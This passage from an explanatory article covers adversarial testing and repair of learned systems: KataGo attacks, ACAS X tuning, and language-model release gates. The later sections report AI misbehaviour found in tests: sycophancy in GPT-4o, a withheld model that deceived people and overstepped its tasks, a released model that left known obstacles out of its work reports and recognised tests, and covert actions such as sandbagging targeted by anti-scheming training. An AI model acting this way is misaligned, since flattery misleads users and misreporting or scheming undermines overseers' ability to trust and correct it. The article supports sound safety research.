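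This procedure also handles the conflict between training on a test and holding it back. Each set of 50 starting positions is used once to test all the policies being compared. The results then help choose the next training data, and the next test uses new positions. Operators did not know which policy they were running.

Across 2,550 test attempts on three real tasks, the new method did better than one that chose starting positions at random. Its final policies succeeded 34, 10 and 16 percentage points more often. These gains combine the effects of choosing starting positions by past failures and, in later rounds, using a second network, trained partly on failures, to choose between possible actions. In simulation, Ankile and colleagues changed only how they collected data, and choosing starting positions by past failures still produced a higher success rate after one round than choosing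 them at random.

This is good evidence that the loop can improve a policy on new cases. It works for a defined range of starting positions that a person can set up at will, and for a task the person can complete from any of them. The environment does not change in response to what the policy has learned.

### Repeated attack and defence in Go

In the board game Go, an opponent can look for a new weakness after every repair. The main experiments targeted KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and with 64 or more it plays at a superhuman level.

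*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. The first successful attacker exploited KataGo's tendency to pass too early. The researchers added a rule that prevented this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the protected program, and it exploited a different weakness, now called the cyclic attack. KataGo surrounds a group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own, fails to detect that the ring is in danger, and loses all of it. The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the protected program playing without search. Human amateurs can easily beat this attacker by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring itself is captured.

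KataGo's developer responded by starting some training games from hand-made positions containing such rings, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against these networks and also tried two other defences. The table shows how often attackers won at different search levels. It also gives each attacker's training compute as a share of the defended program's, including the compute for any earlier attacker it was built from.

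| Defended program | Attacker | Attacker's compute | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% | – | – |
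| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ninth-round cyclic | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | New cyclic | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Different architecture | Retrained cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The "gift" attack, a new type, leads KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. A rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from capturing one back. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and the latest cyclic attack to the training positions. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which beat the updated May 2024 version of KataGo.

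Their second defence was a full loop with nine rounds. In each round, they trained the defender, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then trained a new attacker against the improved defender. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones, so the loop did not simply replace old weaknesses with new ones, as the walking robot's repairs seemed to. The loop did weaken the defender somewhat in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 program won 66% of its games against the final defender.

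To test that final defender, the researchers trained another attacker from an early checkpoint that did not yet use the cyclic attack, and gave it no access to the intermediate defenders. With less than 5% of the final defender's compute, the new attacker still found a cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds did protect against low-compute attacks when the defender searched more. But the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, far more than the defender needs for superhuman play.

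Tseng and colleagues' explanation is that the defences did not generalize across variants of one attack. The successful rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can use the same simple defence each time. The networks seemed to learn to handle the variants in their training games without learning the general rule.

One possible cause was KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge a large ring. The third defence replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits, but a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Changing to this architecture therefore did not remove the weakness, although the retrained attacker had used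 more total compute than the defender, so the result does not show that an attack needs little compute.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a later design mixing the two kinds of network cut a fixed cyclic attacker's success from 70.44% to 23.91%. The paper leaves other attack strategies to future work. KataGo also looked safe against the original attacker after training on hand-made positions, so an attacker trained specifically against the mixed network would be a much stronger test.

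### When the loop should end

In the simplest version of the loop, the policy must meet a fixed requirement for every allowed input. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) study this version mathematically in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. One step finds the best parameters that satisfy the requirement on all failures collected so far. The next searches for an input that still causes a failure and adds it to the collection. The loop ends when no such input exists.

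A small example of theirs, restated for the drone, shows why it matters which failure the search returns. Suppose the drone flies θ metres above a roof, and a gust can push it down by any distance x between 0 and 1 metre. It touches the roof if x is greater than θ. The developers want the smallest safe θ, which is 1, and they start from 0. If the search returns the worst gust, x = 1, they raise θ to 1 and finish after one repair.

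Now suppose the search returns just any gust that causes contact. The gusts it finds could be

x = 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, …, with the Nth equal to 1/2 − 1/(N + 2)

After each failure, the developers raise θ just enough for the policy to survive the gust that caused it. The next gust is slightly stronger, so the policy fails again. Each repair is correct but covers too little, so the loop can run forever without θ reaching 0.5 metres, and every gust between 0.5 and 1 metre remains dangerous.

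Boetius and colleagues prove that the repair loop ends for linear models if the search always returns the worst failure, the requirements are linear, and the set of inputs is bounded and flat-sided. The worst input then lies at one of the set's finitely many corners. They prove a similar result for single artificial neurons. In a full neural network, the worst input can lie anywhere in the set and can move after each repair. The loop may never end if the set is unbounded. Whether it always ends for bounded sets, which are more common in practice, is an open question.

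The endless example shows only what can happen. In the paper's experiments on larger networks, accepting any failure usually completed the repair sooner than insisting on the worst one, even though it often took more rounds, because finding the worst failure was slow. Those searches were also complete, so they would eventually find a failure if one existed. Most stress tests lack that guarantee. If a fuzzer or a trained attacker finds no failure, the search may just have been too weak.

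When both sides can adapt, the closest standard procedure is the double oracle method. It applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side starts with a small collection of strategies, and each round has three steps:

1. Find the best random mix for each side, using only the strategies it has collected.
2. For each side, find the best reply to the opponent's mix from among all the strategies in the game.
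3. Add these replies to the collections.

The method stops when neither reply improves on the current mix, which means neither side can gain by changing its strategy. If the game has a finite number of strategies, the method must eventually stop, because every round before the last adds at least one new strategy.

Suppose a drone can take route A, B or C, and a thief waits on one of them. Both start with only A. The drone's best reply is B, so it adds B, and the thief does the same. Both now choose randomly between A and B, but the drone would be safe on C, so it adds C and the thief follows. Once both choose among all three routes with equal probability, neither can do better. The drone still loses a third of its parcels, so convergence doesn't mean an end to failures. If each side had answered only the other's latest choice, the drone would have kept switching routes and the thief would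 have kept following.

With 1,000 routes, the method would have to collect all of them, because the drone would always be safe on a route that the thief never used. Games with many moves have far more than 1,000 strategies. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the game, at least under unfavourable assumptions about choices the method leaves open. A guarantee that the loop will end may therefore be of little use to a developer who can run only ten rounds.

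The Go experiment departed from the method's conditions in several ways. For example, the method needs the best possible reply in each round, but a trained attacker may get stuck on a poor one. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against the defenders they had trained against, which made those defenders look robust. The ninth attacker beat them all, even when they searched deeply, so it would have been a mistake to stop at the first defender that seemed safe.

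Each attacker also trained only against the newest defender, whereas double oracle uses a mix of all the defenders so far. The defenders' training was closer to double oracle because their data still included games from every earlier round, which probably explains why they kept beating old attackers. Double oracle also lets a defender adopt any strategy in the game, including one that handles every ring, but a neural network has to learn that strategy from examples, and nine rounds supplied only a few variants.

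More rounds might help, but training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest finding ways to produce a wide variety of attacks with less compute. They also suggest policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a version of double oracle that uses trained networks as its replies. PSRO would restore the mix of opponents, though its replies would still be imperfect.

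More recent work on language models somewhat supports the idea that variety helps. In *GPT-Red* (2026), repeatedly training an attacker and a defender raised the defender's robustness on held-out tests fairly steadily. Attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but training them against several defenders at once made the attacks more diverse.

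## Revising an objective after testing: aircraft collision avoidance

The repairs to Go programs and robots changed the cases on which a policy trained. Developers can also change the objective. The effects are easier to trace in ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of an imminent collision, than in a neural network. A computer calculates the ACAS X policy directly from a list of penalties, and the developers published how they revised those penalties after testing.

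### From rules to costs

ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which regulators require on large passenger aircraft. Both systems track nearby aircraft. If a collision may be 20 to 40 seconds away, they issue an advisory, which is an instruction to the pilot such as "climb", "descend" or "level off".

TCAS follows hand-written rules. It extends each aircraft's path in a straight line, assumes its own pilot will respond after five seconds, and works out whether climbing or descending would leave more room. It then picks the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), simulations suggest that TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots comply.

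Pilots don't always follow TCAS's instructions. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they did. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the second crew, which its rules did not allow. Engineers later added a rule for that situation, but changing the rules is slow. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that one small set of changes took nearly six years to develop and validate. They also report that more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal operations.

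ACAS X replaces the rules with a table. The version for airliners describes the situation with five quantities: the two aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the advisory already in force. For each combination of these, the table lists the expected cost of every possible advisory, including no advisory, and the system picks the one with the lowest expected cost.

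The largest penalty by far is for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. There are smaller penalties for issuing an advisory, strengthening it (for example, from a climb of 1,500 feet per minute to 2,500) and reversing it. The computer fills in the table with the ordinary Bellman backup described earlier, working backwards from the moment of potential collision. Kochenderfer and colleagues say this takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

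A made-up example shows how the penalties in the objective determine the policy. Suppose two aircraft are 30 seconds apart and at nearly the same altitude. An advisory now might send the pilot the wrong way, so there is a 30% chance the system will have to reverse it. If the system waits a few seconds, it will need to issue an advisory only 40% of the time and reverse one 2% of the time, but the chance of a near-collision rises from 0.1% to 0.15%.

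| Cost of near-collision | Cost of advisory | Cost of reversal | Expected cost of alerting now | Expected cost of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 50 | 35 | 20 | Wait |
| 100,000 | 10 | 50 | 125 | 155 | Alert now |
| 100,000 | 10 | 200 | 170 | 158 | Wait |

Raising the penalty for a reversal from 50 to 200 makes reversals rarer but near-collisions in this situation 50% more likely, so developers have to repeat all their tests after each revision. The optimized tables contain delays of this kind, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

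### Uncertainty about pilots, aircraft and sensors

To allow for what pilots and aircraft might do next, the table's model gives the other aircraft random accelerations and varies the pilot's response time. An earlier version assumed that pilots always respond in the same way. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that the system can be less safe when pilots depart from this assumption in flight. For example, if every pilot took exactly five seconds to respond, an advisory in the last five seconds before a collision would be useless, so the table would issue none. If some pilots respond faster, a late advisory may help, so the optimized table includes it even though the costs are the same.

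The system also has to work with imprecise information about where the aircraft are now. For instance, it receives the other aircraft's altitude in steps of 25 feet and has to estimate that aircraft's vertical speed. ACAS X keeps a set of possible states weighted by probability, looks up the cost of each action in each state, and takes the weighted average. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft is slightly above and a 30% chance that it is slightly below. If descending costs 20 in the first case and 200 in the second, its average cost is 74, so waiting at a cost of 60 would be better.

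Both methods average over possibilities, so ACAS X has no worst-case objective. In this respect it is closer to domain randomization than to a robust Markov decision process. Its safety depends on assigning roughly the right probabilities to unusual behaviour.

### Fifteen months of revisions

Holland and colleagues describe nine versions of the table, produced over 15 months. The team simulated each version and TCAS in the same encounters. To measure safety, they drew millions of encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic based on nine months of radar recordings. To measure unnecessary alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. Their acceptance gate required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

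The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. All nine versions were much safer than TCAS, so the first version would have passed a gate based on safety alone. But it reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict.

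| Behaviour | Early result compared with TCAS | Revision | Final result compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Nearly five times as many | Higher cost for a reversal, infinite cost for a second one | About two-thirds fewer |
| Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | Tuning to favour crossings only in suitable encounters | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | More | Higher cost for alerts, plus a new cost for large changes in vertical speed | 28% fewer |

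The new cost was necessary because the objective had no term that measured how far an advisory takes pilots from what they are already doing, and changing the weights on existing terms can't penalize that directly.

The final version had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS, and reduced the total number of alerts by at least half. However, ACAS X strengthened its advisories 6% more often than TCAS, which appears to break the rule that it had to match TCAS on every measure. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with a milder advisory and strengthens it only if necessary. This explanation is sensible, but it means the team used judgement as well as the gate.

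The team was also, in a sense, training on its tests, because each round's results determined the next set of costs. The risk of overfitting was probably small, since they were adjusting a modest number of costs and testing on a huge number of encounters. A neural network, by contrast, has enough parameters to fit many individual cases.

### Tuning the costs with a surrogate model

Landings on parallel runways needed separate treatment. Two aircraft may safely fly side by side on these approaches, and one lining up with its runway can appear to be turning towards the other. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that an early ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS in these encounters because the model used to compute its table did not include them. TCAS already alerts so frequently on these approaches that pilots often turn its advisories off, so unnecessary alerts can also reduce safety.

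The developers' solution was a separate table for use against a selected aircraft on a parallel approach. Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, tuned its settings automatically. A surrogate model is a cheap statistical approximation of a slow simulation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a varied set of cost settings, compute a table for each, and score it in simulation by its risk ratio and unnecessary alerts.
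2. Fit the surrogate to these scores, so that it predicts the score of any untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Pick the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best so far.
4. Simulate that setting, add the result to the data and repeat.

A setting can have a large expected improvement because its predicted score is good or because the prediction is very uncertain. Smith tested 80 more settings after the initial set, and the tuned system was safer than TCAS and gave fewer unnecessary alerts. Smith also repeated the search with different weights on the two measures. The surrogate saves simulation time, but people still have to decide how many extra alerts to accept for a given reduction in risk.

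### Searching for the most likely failure

Even millions of random encounters may contain few examples of a rare kind of failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searched for such failures in prototypes of ACAS X. With one later prototype, the chance of a near-collision in encounters from the US traffic model was about 1.7 in 10,000, about 20% lower than with TCAS. In the 2013 results, it was 59% lower than with TCAS. The versions and possibly the simulation settings differed, so the comparison doesn't establish that later tuning made ACAS X less safe.

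Adaptive stress testing uses a second algorithm, the search agent, to control the simulator's randomness. The testers had ACAS X only as compiled software and could not read its internal state, so the agent chooses the simulator's random seeds. The simulator uses these numbers to generate the manoeuvres that pilots make when they are not following an advisory. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter.

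1. The testers draw the aircraft's starting positions and speeds and keep them fixed for the whole search.
2. At each simulated second, the agent picks a seed, and the simulator generates the pilots' next manoeuvres and calculates how probable they were.
3. The agent receives the logarithm of that probability as its reward.
4. At the end of the encounter, it receives a bonus if there was a near-collision. Otherwise it receives a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.
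5. The agent starts the encounter again, reusing promising seeds and trying new ones.

The penalty helps the agent make progress before it has found any failure. The logarithms make it prefer likely failures, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose one path to a near-collision needs three events with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and another needs three with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The first path has a probability of 0.1 and earns −2.3, while the second has a probability of about 0.008 and earns −4.8. Without the logarithms, the agent could report an unlikely failure, such as a pilot swerving into another aircraft at the last moment.

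To decide which seed to reuse at a given point in the encounter, the agent picks the one with the highest value of

average return after this seed + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the agent has tried this seed, and c sets how strongly it favours seeds it has rarely tried. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search.

Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 two-aircraft starting points and found near-collisions from 18 of the starting points. With three aircraft, they found near-collisions from 25 of 100. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none. The 18% and 25% rates are not failure probabilities, because the testers chose starting points likely to cause conflicts and the agent then searched for near-collisions.

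Most of the two-aircraft failures required several unlikely events. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so a pilot told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred hard against the advisory, or suddenly accelerated up or down towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely.

The search with three aircraft exposed a weakness in coordination. The systems exchange messages in pairs so that one aircraft goes up and the other down. With three aircraft, each could receive conflicting messages, and all three would then fly at the same vertical speed as they converged. The ACAS X team already knew that this could happen. In another failure, one aircraft was trapped between two others and may have had no safe response. Under the traffic model, the example of conflicting messages was billions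 of times as likely as the example of the trapped aircraft.

### Comparing failures with those of TCAS

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. They ran a simulator for each system, using the same seeds in both, and rewarded the agent for a near-collision with ACAS X and a wide miss with TCAS. They then repeated the search with the systems swapped. Each search covered 2,700 starting points and kept the ten best paths from each.

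| Search | Paths with a near-collision | Starting points that produced them |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS as baseline | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X as baseline | 39 | 22 |

The number of starting points is the better comparison, because several paths from the same start may be minor variations on one failure. Neither column measures how often the systems fail in use, but both are consistent with the random simulations, in which ACAS X was safer overall.

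ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time if an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. Some TCAS failures came from reversals. By the time the pilots responded to an advisory, the aircraft had already crossed in altitude, so the response brought them closer together. TCAS then reversed its advice, and the same thing happened again.

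The testers reported their findings to the ACAS X team, and the developers of both systems were working on the coordination problem. ACAS X could guard against sudden manoeuvres by alerting earlier, but it would then also alert many pilots who were in no danger. Lee and colleagues considered these manoeuvres so rare that designers had to weigh the unnecessary alerts against the added protection. The repair loops in the previous section, by contrast, added failures to the training data regardless of how likely they were.

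The search could find only failures that its simulator could produce. The simulator modeled perfect sensors and pilots who always complied after a fixed delay. A simulated crew could fly the wrong way during that delay but could not keep ignoring the advisory the way one crew did over Überlingen.

### How regulators accepted ACAS X

In September 2018, the US standards organization RTCA accepted ACAS X as the standard to replace TCAS. Its committees and those of its European counterpart, EUROCAE, include regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and unions for pilots and air traffic controllers. According to Katz and colleagues' 2025 review, the design team regularly presented safety and alert results to these committees, and other organizations often run their own evaluations.

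The risk ratio also has fixed international limits, which *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) gives as 0.18 against aircraft without a collision avoidance system and 0.04 against aircraft with one. Katz and colleagues tested an experimental design that could only tell an aircraft to speed up or slow down, and it exceeded both limits. In a head-on encounter, for example, slowing down only delays the collision.

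The ACAS X team used flight tests to check whether the simulations were realistic. It flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests, then operated the system across the United States for nine months. This second stage led to changes in the warnings that come before an advisory and in the software that tracks other aircraft. After the standard was complete, aviation authorities still had to approve each manufacturer's equipment and its installation on each type of aircraft.

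Regulators accepted a fixed table that does not learn in flight. Manufacturers can install a standard table instead of translating hundreds of rules into their own code. Both ACAS X and TCAS broadcast a record of every advisory they issue, so researchers and regulators can look for problems after release.

### Tuning a neural network in the same way

In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022), Cone, Owen and colleagues tried to replace the table with a neural network. They compared the network with ACAS Xu, a version for large unmanned aircraft that uses separate tables for turning and for climbing or descending. A single table for both would need terabytes of storage, while a network can choose a combined manoeuvre directly.

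Cone and colleagues' reward included penalties for near-collisions, alerts, reversals and ending an alert. The last penalty keeps the network from avoiding the reversal penalty by ending one advisory and then issuing the opposite one. They held the near-collision penalty constant and used a surrogate to search for the other three. The chosen setting reduced the alert penalty to about one-fourteenth of its previous value and made the reversal penalty about 1.7 times as large.

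| System | Near-collision | Alert | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with original penalties | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Network with tuned penalties | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.10% | 19.5% | 0.29% |

Tuning reduced near-collisions by 61%, but they were still about 2.4 times as likely as with ACAS Xu. The final comparison used the same encounters as the tuning, so it may slightly understate the network's risk.

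The larger difficulty was that the same penalties could produce very different policies. Cone and colleagues trained three networks for each penalty setting and kept the best. With one setting, the three networks issued alerts in 19%, 92% and 32% of encounters. The surrogate kept selecting such settings because the variation made them appear worth exploring. The researchers eventually chose some settings by hand instead.

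### What other learned policies lack

An explicit objective and encounters based on real traffic were not enough for Cone and colleagues, who lacked a reliable way to find the best policy for a given objective. When the ACAS X table behaves badly, developers can usually look for the cause in its costs or its model of the world. With a network, the cause may also be an unlucky training run, and changing the costs in response could make things worse. Training several networks per setting helps developers tell whether an unlucky run is the cause, but it multiplies the amount of training needed.

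The table is possible only because a few numbers describe an encounter well enough. A robot that works from camera images has no such short description. Its developers may still be able to set separate penalties for dropping, breaking or missing an object, which would make it easier to see what a revision is meant to change.

The developers also needed traffic data to judge whether a failure was likely enough to justify more alerts. The robot-arm benchmark in the first section has no equivalent data. Even in aviation, developers have to rely on expert judgement for new kinds of aircraft with little recorded traffic. Other pilots don't try to make ACAS X fail, but frequencies from past data are a poor guide when someone is looking for weaknesses, as in the Go experiments, where attackers were trained to make KataGo fail.

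ACAS X had years of outside review and a predecessor in service to compare every version against. Waymo also has large amounts of real traffic data, but its software updates can reach most of the fleet within weeks. A company that updates a learned policy this quickly can't put every version through years of review. It could still choose a set of measures in advance, compare each update with the previous version on all of them, and let outsiders see the results.

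## Release tests and retraining for language models

Developers of language models also revise their training objectives after testing, but they usually have less time than the ACAS X team had, and their measures are harder to define. Whether a chatbot flatters its users depends partly on who judges the conversation, while radar can show whether two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has described in detail how one such revision went wrong.

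### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

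OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains model updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and included fresher data.

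Each change to GPT‑4o had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while each of two new signals gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If developers give one new signal 20% of the weight, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they give each new signal 20%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Testing each change separately would not reveal this, so developers have to catch it by testing the combined model.

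OpenAI ran several kinds of test on the combined model:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
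| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | – | OpenAI had none in its release process |

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to earn. A model trained to win approval would do well in the trial whether or not its answers had improved. Of the checks OpenAI ran, hands-on testing depended least on users' approval, and it was the only one that indicated a problem.

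Before releasing an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had not told its expert testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company weighed good test results against a vague sense of unease. It released the update because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Testers' unease should not always stop a release. Suppose one update in ten has a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 25% chance of being faulty, compared with 10% for updates overall. A developer who rejected every such update would reject three sound ones for each faulty one. It would be better to delay the release for a few days and work out what is bothering the testers, which in this case might have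 led someone to write a sycophancy test.

The company then said it would train the model explicitly away from sycophancy and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised to treat issues such as deception, hallucination and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.

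Long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, because a user could be satisfied for months with a chatbot that agrees with everything. Neither account gives sycophancy scores from before and after the repair, so outsiders can't use them to judge how well the new training worked.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of the kind of behaviour it had promised to start treating as a reason to block releases. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reported poor results from the model's alignment tests. The model showed a stronger tendency than earlier models to deceive and to overstep the limits of its tasks. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, also reports failures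 on honesty.

In November, the company described its wider process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarizes it. A model has to pass a safety review, which covers both the model and its safeguards, before it can move from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
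| Research | In isolated computer systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In employees' real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, monitoring and classifiers that block dangerous uses |
| External deployment | With the public | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model. Alignment tests matter more at the later stages because the model is no longer isolated. OpenAI says it can't rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, given the current state of research.

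An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Jackson thinks shelving the model was probably right, but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. As with Waymo, outsiders can see that a gate exists but can't easily check where the threshold is. Withholding a model reassures them about that one decision, but to judge the gate they would also need to know about the models that narrowly passed.

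### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI published GPT-6.2 Astra's system card, the report that accompanies a release, on 17 November. The company does not appear to have disclosed the test scores of the rejected model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the threshold it missed, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a retrained version of that model or came from a separate training run. If it came from a separate run, OpenAI may have rejected one candidate and accepted another without repairing anything.

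*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's main findings on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released together. OpenAI went through a small version of the repair loop during development. It found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse.

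OpenAI also updated some of its alignment evaluations and reran the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on the new versions, according to a note added to that model's card on 22 September (OpenAI, 2026). Rerunning the old model is good practice because otherwise a change in the test could look like a change in behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", while the original contents of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) list "Coding Deception" instead. The two may be versions of the same test.

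The new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, a coding model might say that it had finished a program without mentioning that it could not run one of the tests. This form of dishonesty got worse in a model that OpenAI released, so OpenAI's gate, unlike the ACAS X team's rule, does not require each model to match its predecessor on every measure.

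Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, which gives some support to the claim that tests will become more misleading. Whether the challenge grows depends on how people use the models, since a model that misbehaves in the same share of tasks will cause more trouble if people give it longer tasks and wider access.

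After the release, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most of the feedback was negative. He describes a model that is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the model's intelligence but acknowledged that the company still had to make it more pleasant to work with. Mowshowitz's account is one commentator's reading of early reactions, but it resembles the GPT-4o case, in which training on a measure of quality worsened something the measure left out.

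### Training against covert behaviour

Scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims, is much harder to detect than sycophancy, which is easy to see in a conversation once someone looks for it. Penalizing scheming could teach a model to scheme more carefully, and this worry is behind the argument over training on tests.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They used covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a proxy for scheming. The proxy is broad, since a model might hide a mistake without having any long-term plan.

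The training method, deliberative alignment, gives the model written principles and teaches it to reason about them before it acts. In this study, the principles told the model not to take covert actions or strategically deceive people. The objective therefore covers the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. The researchers hoped this would work better than a list of forbidden acts in situations unlike those in training.

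The researchers used 26 evaluations, containing more than 180 environments in total, that they had held back from training and that differed substantially from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini, a roughly 30-fold reduction in each case. Some serious failures remained.

### When a model recognizes a test

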